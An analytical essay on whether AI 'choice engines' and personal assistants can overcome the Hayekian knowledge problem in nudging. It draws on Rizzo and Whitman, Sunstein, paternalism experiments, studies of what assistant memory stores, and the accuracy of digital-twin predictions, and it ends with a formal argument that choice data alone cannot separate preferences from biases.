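In the 1930s and 1940s, economists disagreed about whether a central planner could do as well as a market. Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that even a clever, well-meaning planner could not, because the necessary facts are scattered among many people, each of whom knows a little about their own situation. A planner may know what it costs on average to make a tonne of steel, but the owner of a particular plant knows what it costs there. She also has a stronger motive to get the figure right, since she loses money if she gets it wrong. Markets can use her knowledge without anyone collecting it, because it affects what she buys and sells, and so affects prices.

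Some of what she knows is tacit, meaning she can't fully put it into words. She may have a rough sense of how far she could speed up production and what that would do to her workers' morale, without being able to explain it to a ministry.

The economists Rizzo and Whitman apply this argument to nudging in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021). Behavioural economists have general knowledge, for instance that many people in experiments give extra weight to the present. But to improve one person's choices, a nudger needs facts about that person, who usually has better access to them. Like Hayek's claim, this one is comparative. Showing that people choose imperfectly justifies nudging them only if the nudger would do better with the information actually available.

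### Rizzo and Whitman's list

The first item on the list is the person's true preferences, by which Rizzo and Whitman mean purified preferences. Like Infante and colleagues, they doubt that people always have such preferences, and point out that inconsistent preferences can usually be made consistent in more than one way.

A nudger also has to know how large each bias is, because too strong a correction creates new mistakes. In the bedtime model of present bias, suppose a rested morning is worth 6 units to the user and the videos they would miss are worth v. Going to bed is better whenever v is below 6. At eleven o'clock, a user with β = ½ counts the morning as only 3, so a nudge that adds 3 units in favour of bed corrects the bias exactly. A user with β = 0.9 counts the morning as 5.4, and without a nudge makes a mistake only when v is between 5.4 and 6. With the same nudge, this user goes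 to bed whenever v is below 8.4, which is a mistake on evenings when v is between 6 and 8.4. Unless such evenings are rare, the nudge makes their mistakes more frequent.

Many people already correct for their own biases. They make resolutions, avoid tempting places, promise themselves rewards and ask friends to check on them. Outsiders can easily misread these methods. Someone who sees a dieter eating dessert on a Saturday may think she is breaking her diet, when she allows herself dessert at weekends. People also talk decisions over with family and friends, and Rizzo and Whitman cite considerable evidence that small groups are less biased than individuals. A nudger who assumes that people are as biased in daily life as in a laboratory will therefore tend to overcorrect.

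People also adapt to being nudged. Rizzo and Whitman find no reliable evidence that drinking fewer sugary drinks makes people lose weight, perhaps because they eat more of something else. People who rely on outside help may also stop practising self-control and get worse at it. As evidence, Rizzo and Whitman cite a study in which two weeks of practice improved people's self-control even in unrelated tasks. But research that treats willpower as a kind of muscle has often failed to replicate, so the worry that nudges weaken self-control is less well supported than the worry that people make up for sugary drinks with other food.

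Biases also interact. Present bias makes people put too little effort into things that pay off later, while overconfidence makes them expect too much from their effort. Someone with both may work about as hard as they should, and correcting only the overconfidence would make them work too little. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets raise the same problem. Smokers supposedly lack willpower and think they are luckier than other smokers, but by one well-known estimate they already overrate the dangers of smoking in general. To choose the right picture, a designer would have to know how large all three errors are and how they combine.

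Finally, people differ in every one of these respects. In a study by the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, 29 percent of people were present-biased about money, but 37 percent had the opposite bias, giving extra weight to the future. For food, the figures were 15 and 7 percent. Biases varied more within demographic groups than between them, so knowing someone's age or income doesn't help much in predicting their biases. A government that gives everyone the same nudge will correct some people too much and others too little. To find out whether the nudge did any good overall, the government would need to know how all these traits are distributed.

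### Sunstein's five questions

Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, accepts that planners are often ignorant. To reduce this problem, he suggests that officials look at what people choose when conditions favour good judgement, rather than theorise about what people would want if they were rational. He divides this approach into five questions, and Rizzo and Whitman answer each of them.

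| What do people choose when they … | Sunstein's example | Rizzo and Whitman's reply |
|---|---|---|
| are unaffected by irrelevant features of the presentation? | Employees who make the same pension choice whether they have to opt in or opt out | A default can be relevant: employees may take it as advice, or use it to save effort |
| are informed? | Car buyers who have learned what fuel will cost them | Informed people often have higher incomes and may want different things |
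| choose actively? | Programmes that ask everyone to make a decision | This removes inertia and procrastination, but leaves other biases in place |
| are free of, say, present bias? | Shoppers who see clearly what an efficient appliance would save | Removing one bias may expose another that it was offsetting |
| take a broad view and pay attention? | Customers who can see fees that sellers usually hide | Nobody gives a decision full attention, and an analyst can blame inattention for any choice they dislike |

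The method uses some people's choices as a guide to what others would want, so it depends on the two groups being alike in other ways. Sunstein is open about this. He notes that people may differ, then writes, "But suppose that there is no such heterogeneity." Rizzo and Whitman call this an "assume-away-tion". Their best example is retirement saving. People who understand pensions tend to earn more, which by itself makes them more likely to want one. A low-paid employee who learned everything about pensions might still prefer to have the money now.

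An experiment can avoid this difficulty by giving information to people chosen at random. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel did this with car buyers. They described fuel savings in vivid terms, such as trips to Hawaii, and used a quiz to check that people had understood. The information had no detectable effect on which cars they bought. Perhaps the buyers cared more about legroom and acceleration, as Rizzo and Whitman think likely. But they may have forgotten the figures by the time they bought a car, or not trusted them. In support of the opposite view, Sunstein cites another study, which found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. So economists have not settled whether buyers are making a mistake, even for cars and petrol, where the stakes are in money.

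Sunstein claims only that we learn "not everything, but something" from such experiments, which seems right. For example, they can show that ignorance of fuel costs isn't what keeps people from buying efficient cars. A government that knows this can avoid paying for a new label, but it can't learn from these experiments which car any particular buyer should drive.

### From mass nudges to choice engines

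Sunstein's case for AI starts from the same differences between people that Rizzo and Whitman cite against him. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2024) describes three measures that help some people and harm others. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people they are meant to help. Home energy reports save people money on average, but some would pay not to receive them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks also influence the wrong people most, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing them. A regulator who looks only at average effects would miss these differences.

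His remedy is the choice engine, which collects some information about a person and their preferences and recommends one or more options. A simple version is a filter. Someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours gets a list of those that qualify. A more ambitious version would correct for the user's biases. If a car costs $800 more than a rival but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years, a buyer with present bias might pass it over. The engine could label it "Best For You" and show the others on request. A more paternalistic engine could prompt the buyer to confirm the choice of a less economical car, or require several clicks to get it, and a highly paternalistic one could leave that car out.

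In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) presents choice engines as a way to serve the values of Hayek and John Stuart Mill, who both argued that individuals know their own situation best. An engine could make up for users' biases and lack of information while respecting their autonomy and dignity. Users would remain free to refuse its advice, which Sunstein considers important because people care about different things.

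Sunstein has worried about the dangers of choice engines from the start. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he warns that companies might use them to exploit people's biases, and that the engines might have biases of their own, including some that no human has. In *Brave New World?*, he illustrates the first danger by asking ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, and it gave him ten techniques and some remarks about ethics. He also concedes, citing Rizzo and Whitman, that an engine might know too little about a person's tastes and values. Elsewhere, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he follows Hayek in doubting that AI can predict what happens in complex systems whose parts influence one another. A person's job, family and health arguably form such a system.

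Given these concessions, Sunstein shows only that a well-informed choice engine would do better than a uniform label, not that an engine would be well informed. His trials of ChatGPT are weak evidence that it would be. He told it that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it listed eight breeds, including golden retrievers and Rottweilers. Sunstein, who knows a lot about dogs, thought the list matched his tastes almost perfectly. But a list of eight popular large breeds would match the tastes of most people who like large dogs.

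He is more convincing about pensions. He admits that it may be very hard to identify the right plan for a risk-averse fifty-year-old man with two children and a salary of $150,000, but an employer needs to know much less about an employee to rule out many plans, such as those with needlessly high fees.

### What personal data could add

An assistant with years of a user's messages, purchases and calendar entries has information that no government department has. There is a separate empirical literature on how accurately AI systems can predict individuals from such records, but even very good records would fill some of the gaps on Rizzo and Whitman's list better than others.

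Data help a nudger most with the problem that people differ. A nudger with one user doesn't need to know how present bias varies across the population or how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But it does need enough data about that user. When the user is new, or faces a kind of decision for the first time, an assistant has to guess from what similar people did.

An assistant can also learn from data much of what people do to correct themselves. It may have seen the user set an alarm labelled "go to bed", or discuss a diet that allows dessert at weekends. If it hasn't, it can ask. It will still miss a partner calling the user to bed, and habits that users have never noticed or couldn't describe.

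An assistant is well placed to learn how the user adapts to a nudge, since it can try one and observe the result. If the user closes the video app after the reminder and switches to another, a week of records may show it. A regulator would wait years for comparable evidence about sugary drinks. But the assistant won't see the user pick up a novel instead and read until 1 a.m. To find out whether months of reminders have weakened the user's self-control, it would have to compare them with months without reminders.

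The size of a bias is harder to establish. The records can show that the user plans to be in bed by eleven and gets there at one, but calling the difference a bias requires a standard for what they should have done. Such a standard sometimes exists. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, reports that comparisons with algorithms have exposed biases in doctors who decide whom to test for heart attacks, such as giving too much weight to the patient's current symptom. Researchers can check those decisions against whether the patient had a heart attack, but nobody can check the user's bedtime against a similar fact. Sunstein acknowledges that even a claim of present bias assumes that the person at eleven at night and the person at seven in the morning are one person whose interests at both times count.

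Interactions between biases are even harder to work out. To separate overconfidence from impatience, an assistant would need situations in which one changes and the other doesn't, and these are rare in ordinary life. It could instead test a nudge as a whole and check whether the user ends up better off, but it would again need to know what counts as better off for this user.

The other items therefore depend on true preferences, which are also what records help least to identify. An assistant could apply Sunstein's five questions to a single person and look at what the user chooses when rested, informed and undistracted. This improves on using informed employees to guide uninformed ones, because it avoids the objection that other people are different. But it leaves open which of the user's moods count as good conditions. A user may be most cautious when rested, but also least able then to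 imagine how much they will want company on a Friday night. Data on choices can't settle this alone, for reasons that can be stated precisely in mathematics.

Hayek's plant owner also had an incentive that data don't provide. She knew her costs partly because she would suffer for getting them wrong. If an assistant nudges a user to go to bed on a night when they should have stayed up, the user bears the loss. The company that runs the assistant may never hear of it, and may profit from other mistakes. This is one reason the self-interested designers who worry Sunstein are part of the knowledge problem as well as a matter for consumer protection law.

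### Knowledge that comes from choosing

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord in reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that an assistant can't collect much of the missing knowledge because it doesn't exist yet. According to McCord, Sunstein uses only half of Hayek's argument, the half in which markets gather what people already know. If that were all markets did, an AI system that gathered this knowledge better would weaken the case for leaving people alone. But McCord thinks that people acquire this knowledge by facing uncertainty, living with the consequences of their choices and adjusting, and that they never acquire it if a choice engine chooses for them. He also cites Mill, who compared judgement to a muscle that grows only with use.

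The flat-hunter who can't say how much floor space a shorter commute is worth fits this argument well. They may work out an answer by visiting flats, taking one and finding they don't mind the train. Until then, there is no answer for an assistant to find. If the assistant ranks the flats anyway and the flat-hunter takes the top one, they will learn whether they like it, but they may never ask themselves what they want from a home.

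However, people can learn from living with a result even if they didn't choose it on their own. After years of late nights, the bedtime user may not know how it feels to be rested for a whole week. Two weeks of early nights would teach them, whether those nights began with a resolution or a reminder. A nudge would then give them an experience that their own choices have prevented. They would miss practice in deciding, which matters more for some decisions than for others. The user decides every night when to go to bed, so they have plenty of opportunity to improve. People choose a pension once or twice and find out how it went decades later, when it is too late to apply the lesson. For such choices, other people's experience is often the best guide, and an assistant can supply it.

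McCord's evidence that the damage has begun is suggestive at best. In one experiment, high-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems, but 17 percent lower in an exam without it. That is good evidence that help can get in the way of learning. But students who practised with a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who practised without AI. Schoolwork also has correct answers, which a preference between flats may not. McCord's other studies concern how badly people judge AI's effect on their performance. None of them follows people who hand over their everyday choices, so nobody has shown that those people lose track of what they want.

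The argument also has a social version, closer to Hayek's own interest in competition as a "discovery procedure". Recommendations are useful partly because some people chose for themselves, tried something unusual and liked it. If nearly everyone followed a choice engine, its records would increasingly reflect its own past advice, and it would learn less from them. Its designers could have it occasionally suggest something unfamiliar, but the users who got those suggestions would be taking part in an experiment, and the designers ought to tell them so.

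An engine can leave more decisions to its users. Sunstein imagines a "Keep It Simple" version that shows a few options and a "Tell Me Everything" version that gives the details. But he also suggests that AI might pick the version for each user, based on its estimate of what they would choose if informed and unbiased. That would be circular, because the engine would need to know a user's purified preferences before it could decide how much to leave to them. It could avoid this problem by asking users which version they want.

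### Whose preferences fill the gaps

Nudgers who don't know what someone wants have to rely on something else, and Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) found in *What Motivates Paternalism?* that people often rely on their own ideals. In Cologne, 303 participants acted as choice architects and decided which of three payment plans to offer another person. One menu offered €15 in six months, €3 today with €9 in six months, or €6 today with €1 in six months. The architects could remove options, advise against them or write a message, and none of this affected their own pay.

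The architects removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time and the most patient only 5 percent of the time, and mostly believed that this helped. Removing an option goes further than a nudge, but their advice followed the same pattern, even among architects who never removed anything. Ambuehl and colleagues then tested whether the architects were worried about present bias. If they were, they should have intervened less when every payment came at least a week later, because nobody could then have money immediately. Instead, they intervened slightly more. The more patient architects were in their own choices, the more patience they imposed on others. They also overestimated how many people shared their tastes.

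Better information did make a difference. The architects were more lenient with people who described themselves as impatient and content than with those who were impatient and unhappy about it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that knowledge will end projection. A later experiment from Cologne, reported in Grossmann's *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), is less encouraging. Architects dealt with someone choosing between a certain €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average. They intervened over 60 percent less often when that person knew the odds. In one version, the person didn't know the odds, but Grossmann told the architects what the person would have chosen if they had. This removed the knowledge problem, since the architects only had to follow the informed preference.

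Many didn't. They took account of the other person's preference, but their own mattered to a similar extent. In a model that Grossmann fitted to the results, their own preference has a weight of about a third. Architects also favored the safe option more than either person's preference explained. When architect and chooser both preferred the certain €15, the architect imposed it in about 80 percent of cases. When both preferred the lottery, the architect imposed it in only 52 percent, so almost half of these choosers got an option that neither person wanted. Grossmann suspects that the architects were trying to spare the other person regret.

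Neither experiment involved AI, and the finding about the architects' own tastes may not carry over directly, since it is unclear whether an AI system has tastes to project. But when an assistant knows little about a user, its recommendations could reflect the ideals of its developers, those of the people who rate its answers, or its training text, which includes a great deal of advice in favour of saving, sleep and vegetables. The preference for the safe option looks more likely to carry over because it didn't depend on the architects' tastes. A company also has a reason to prefer advice that users won't regret and blame on the company.

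These are conjectures, but Grossmann's design suggests a way to test them. Researchers could give an assistant clear evidence that a user who understands the harms of lost sleep still prefers late nights, and see how often it recommends going to bed early. If it often does, more data about the user won't help.

Such a leaning would matter more in an assistant than in a person. The architects in Cologne disagreed with one another, so an impatient chooser might have met a lenient one. A widely used assistant, however, could lean the same way with millions of people. But a developer who found the leaning could try to correct it for all of them at once.

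## How much assistants know about a user and how well AI predicts individuals

Sunstein's answer to the knowledge problem assumes that AI systems hold detailed information about individuals and can learn from it how one person differs from another. Researchers can check both assumptions, because companies describe what their assistants store, some users have donated their records for study, and experiments have compared models' predictions about particular people with what those people said or did.

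### What assistants store

OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first, it wrote short notes during a conversation, called saved memories, which it could use in later ones. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past conversations and summarises what may be useful, and in June 2026 it began moving users to a system built on that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its announcement of the new system, says that a good memory carries facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. An old note might still place a user in Singapore long after a trip, so the new process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip ends. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored. Google's Gemini now has a similar page, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

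Gemini can also read data from other services, called connected apps, if the user turns this feature on. It is off by default. Google lists email, calendars, documents, photos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. A user's emails and photos often contain many times more data than the model can read at once, so the system searches them for whatever seems relevant to a request.

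These records show what a user did more reliably than why. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's description of the system, lists known errors. Gemini may infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner.

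*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested copies of their data and donated them to the study. The files contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". Only 4 percent of the messages contained such a request, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent of the entries without being asked.

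They then used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to classify the entries, and checked a sample by hand. They found that 52 percent of the entries contained psychological information. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire, a category that included preferences and goals, while far fewer recorded emotions or beliefs. One entry, "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation", could also describe the bedtime user.

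Most entries stayed close to what users had typed. GPT-4o classified 77 percent as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14 percent as following logically from them, and 9 percent as having weak support or none. Dash and colleagues also report that 84 percent of entries are grounded in the user's own text, but they measured this by shared words and included earlier memories in the text they compared, so a mistaken memory could make a later one look well supported. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

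Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share of automatic entries in a larger and very different sample. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their histories in February 2026. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu for requests to remember something, allowing for misspellings, and found none before 95.36 percent of the updates.

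Both searches would miss a request worded differently, such as "from now on, answer in Spanish". OpenAI also disclosed the automatic saving, stating in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. Both studies examined the older saved memories, whereas the newer system normally stores things without a request.

An assistant's memory can record a temporary state as a lasting trait, which matters for nudging. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, who changed the details to protect the user, an assistant stored a question about a recent illness as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". An assistant could similarly store a week of late nights before a deadline as a preference for staying up late.

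### Simulating a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to predict individuals from rich personal data. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and views. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Two weeks later, they did all three again. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person would.

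The original version became famous for its 85 percent score. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is the simulations' accuracy in predicting people's survey answers divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and the simulation matches 68, it scores 68/80, or 85 percent, although it got only 68 percent of the answers right. Simulations that knew only demographic facts, such as age, sex and race, scored about 70 percent on the same scale.

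The scaling makes sense, because a model shouldn't be penalized for missing an answer that the person would not have repeated. But a model can predict a person's answers more reliably than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question on eight occasions out of ten. Two of their answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time. A scaled score of 100 percent therefore doesn't mean the model has learned everything about the person.

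The latest version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives unscaled results for the survey, along with some simple comparisons.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
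| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone requires no information about any individual and would score about 75 percent on the scaled measure (59.3/79.5). Demographics add only about one point to the raw score. The interview and survey answers together add 13.5 points, which is two-thirds of the gap between the score for the most common answer and people's own consistency. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn a good deal about a particular person from rich data. Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with a generic one that had no personal information. The simulations with the richest data matched the real person 73 percent of the time and the generic simulation 64 percent of the time. Simulations with only demographics matched the generic simulation more often than the real person.

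The two-hour interviews and long questionnaire, which helped the model a lot in predicting survey answers, did not help it predict choices in the economic games. In these games, participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Those with demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. People were fairly consistent, since their own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21. An assistant might do better because it has records of real choices as well as conversations, but five short games are too little evidence to show how much better.

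### Digital twins and what most people share

A digital twin is a model meant to answer questions as a particular real person would. The most thorough test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), used a group of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, reasoning and finances. An earlier test on this group found that twins were 72 percent accurate, which is 88 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but it did not compare twins with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared 164 of their responses with their twins'.

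They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship.

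| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the model's accuracy came from assumptions about people in general. Giving it the 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014 compared with giving it no personal information. The gain over giving it 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The answers improved correlation more, but it was still low at 0.20.

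A model can be accurate without knowing much about anyone. Suppose an assistant predicts a user's answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would swap an hour of television for an hour of sleep, and 80 percent of people give the same answer to each question. Compare three ways of predicting the answers of a user who gives the common answer to eight questions and the unusual answer to two.

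| Method | Common answers predicted | Unusual answers predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the common answer every time | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% |
| Use the user's records, with one false alarm | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 80% |
| Use the user's records, with no false alarms | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 90% |

The method in the top row would make the same ten predictions for every user. It misses only the two answers that set this user apart, so if people repeat their own answers 90 percent of the time, it scores 89 percent on the scaled measure. The method in the middle row has learned something about the user, but it is no more accurate because it also predicted an unusual answer where the user gave an ordinary one.

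The two unusual answers matter most for nudging, because an employer who set the same default for everyone could have chosen just as well on the other eight questions. The case for replacing uniform defaults with a personal assistant therefore depends on how well the assistant can tell when its user has unusual preferences.

Correlation is better than average accuracy at showing whether a model can tell people apart, but it can improve without the predictions getting any closer to people's real answers. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. From demographics, a model might predict 3 for both. With full personal data, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still wrong by one point for each. The correct order would be useful to a researcher comparing people,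 but an assistant with only one user needs to know how that user feels.

Later studies have found a similar weakness. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using the same group of Americans. The twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer data improved some results, but not reliably. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) used a Dutch panel whose members answer surveys over many years. The simulated respondents did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers.

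Part of the problem is how models use the data, and better methods may produce more accurate predictions from the same records. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selected the past answers relevant to each new question and gave the model those instead of the person's whole transcript. This raised the share of exactly correct answers from about 57 to 62 percent for a small OpenAI model.

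It is less clear why Park and colleagues' simulations did so much better than Peng and colleagues' twins. Park and colleagues used a newer model, but Peng and colleagues had tried several others, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. The questions probably explain more of the difference. The General Social Survey asks about work, family, religion and politics, which also come up when people talk about their lives. Park and colleagues estimated that participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked about things participants had barely mentioned in their earlier answers. If this explanation is right, assistants will predict users best on subjects the users have often discussed, and worst when users face a decision for the first time, such as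 choosing a pension.

People's casual writing may also reveal less than an interview does. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and predictions were worse for people with extreme traits. But the models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current assistants.

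### Finding preferences in long conversations

An assistant's daily work is to infer from old conversations what a user would like now, and several benchmarks test this more directly than survey questions do. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which has 1,000 invented users, the leading models of the time struggled to infer preferences that users had not stated outright, and a small model trained for the task beat OpenAI's GPT-5. *APeB* (2026) found that users' histories contained usable evidence of their preferences. A conventional recommender system trained on such data gained a lot from the histories, while general-purpose language models gained little.

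A model can also do well on such tests by stereotyping, for instance by assuming that engineers like short answers. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for preferences about writing style, prevents this by linking users' traits to their preferences arbitrarily, so a model can beat the baseline only by learning from the conversations.

The hardest of these tests, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), concerns preferences that have changed. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally an event in a user's life changes what they want, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. One user likes to discuss philosophy through probing questions, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct answers. The model must later choose which of five replies suits the user best. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies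 fits the old preference.

The researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. This removed most questions that a model could answer by guessing what people generally like, so the test focuses on cases like the two unusual answers in the earlier example. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 percent of the time, and ten models did worse than chance. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been random.

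Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5 percent right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 28.5 percent. Neither did better when the researchers removed all irrelevant conversations, which suggests that finding the relevant ones was not the main difficulty. But when they added one sentence in which the user stated the change, Gemini's score rose by 11 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 22.

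However, the users were simulated, and the correct answers were based on another AI model's output about how the event would change their preferences. Three people read the relevant conversations for 60 of the questions, and a majority chose the intended preference 87 percent of the time, so most of the changes were at least plausible. But a real chief executive might still enjoy probing questions after a day of giving orders, in which case an assistant would be right to keep asking them.

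To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that may be noise, since people also change their ratings for no particular reason. But if even half of the change is real, an assistant that relies on last year's conversations will often be out of date. The benefit of the one added sentence suggests that simply asking the user whether anything has changed would help.

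### Predicting a choice and knowing a preference

*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), which announced Gemini's access to personal data, gives an example of how it could go wrong. Gemini finds hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and concludes that the user loves golf, when the user actually loves their son, who plays. Gemini could use the photos to predict correctly where the user will be on Saturday and still choose a birthday present the user wouldn't like.

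Most of the tests above score a model on whether it matches what people said or did, so they also reward it for reproducing people's mistakes. If a man would pick the wrong electricity tariff because he misread the table, a perfect model of him would pick the same one. This is the right standard for forecasting behaviour, but the model's choice doesn't show which tariff he should have.

Twins often fail in the opposite direction, by being better informed and more rational than the people they represent. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. However, the economic games show that a twin's choices can't be treated as the person's preferences with the errors removed. In those games, the simulations followed a textbook idea of rationality and moved towards whatever earned the most money. Someone who shares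 money with a stranger may simply want to be generous, so the simulation would be replacing their values rather than correcting a mistake.

From a few months of viewing history, an assistant could predict with great confidence that the bedtime user will watch videos until 1 a.m. More nights of history would make the prediction more certain, but they wouldn't show whether the user endorses staying up or merely gives in to the urge. There is a mathematical proof that choice data has this limit.

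An assistant could instead try to predict, for example, what the user would say about their bedtime on a calm afternoon. Park and colleagues' results suggest that models can be fairly good at predicting what people say about themselves. Such a prediction is closer to a reflective preference than viewing history is, and it might help when the user is unavailable. When the user is available, though, the assistant could just ask them, which takes ten seconds.

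Suppose an assistant has stored a user's viewing history and a note that reads "User wants to be in bed by eleven". Training it to predict what the user will do tonight will teach it to give the note very little weight, because the user is rarely in bed by then. But the note may be more useful than the viewing history for deciding whether to send a reminder at ten to eleven.

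## Why choice data alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

An assistant can predict a user's bedtime from their viewing history without knowing when the user wants to go to bed, because behaviour depends on both what people want and how they decide. To infer what the user wants, the assistant also has to know how the user makes decisions, including the mistakes they make.

### Two users with the same viewing history

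A simple version of the bedtime problem makes this exact. At eleven o'clock, a user compares v, the enjoyment of two more hours of videos, with s, the value of the sleep they would lose. Present bias multiplies s, which pays off only tomorrow, by some number b below 1 (the β of the standard model). The user watches whenever

v > b × s.

Imagine two users, Ada and Ben. Ada values the sleep at 3 and has no present bias (b = 1), so her b × s is 3. Ben values the sleep at 7.5 but has a strong present bias (b = 0.4), so his b × s is also 3. Both watch whenever the videos are worth more than 3 and go to bed otherwise. The assistant couldn't tell them apart from years of records, even if it knew exactly how much they enjoyed each video.

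Yet on an evening when v = 4, a nudge that gets them to bed leaves Ada worse off and Ben better off. Both give up 4, but Ada gains 3 in return, for a net loss of 1, while Ben gains 7.5, for a net gain of 3.5.

| Enjoyment of the videos (v) | What both users do | Effect of steering Ada to bed | Effect of steering Ben to bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go to bed | None | None |
| 4 | Watch | −1 | +3.5 |
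| 6 | Watch | −3 | +1.5 |
| 8 | Watch | −5 | −0.5 |

The assistant could accept that it can't tell which kind of user it has and act on the probabilities. When v = 4, steering is worthwhile on average if the chance that the user is like Ben is above about 22 percent (1 ÷ 4.5). But the assistant can't get that chance from the viewing history. Ada and Ben would produce the same history, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it leaves the odds between them unchanged. This is a failure of identification, which means that even an unlimited amount of the available data could not single out one answer. The history identifies only the product of b and s, and any pair of numbers that multiply to 3 fits it equally well.

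### A choice made the day before

Suppose the assistant asks the user on Monday to make a binding choice between videos and sleep for Tuesday night. Both options are now in the future, so the user compares b × v with b × s, and the b cancels out. If v = 4, Ada picks the videos because 4 is more than 3, and Ben picks sleep because 4 is less than 7.5. The assistant could find each user's switching point, 3 for Ada and 7.5 for Ben, by asking about evenings with better or worse programmes. Ben's switching point at eleven o'clock is 3, so his present bias is 3 ÷ 7.5 = 0.4.

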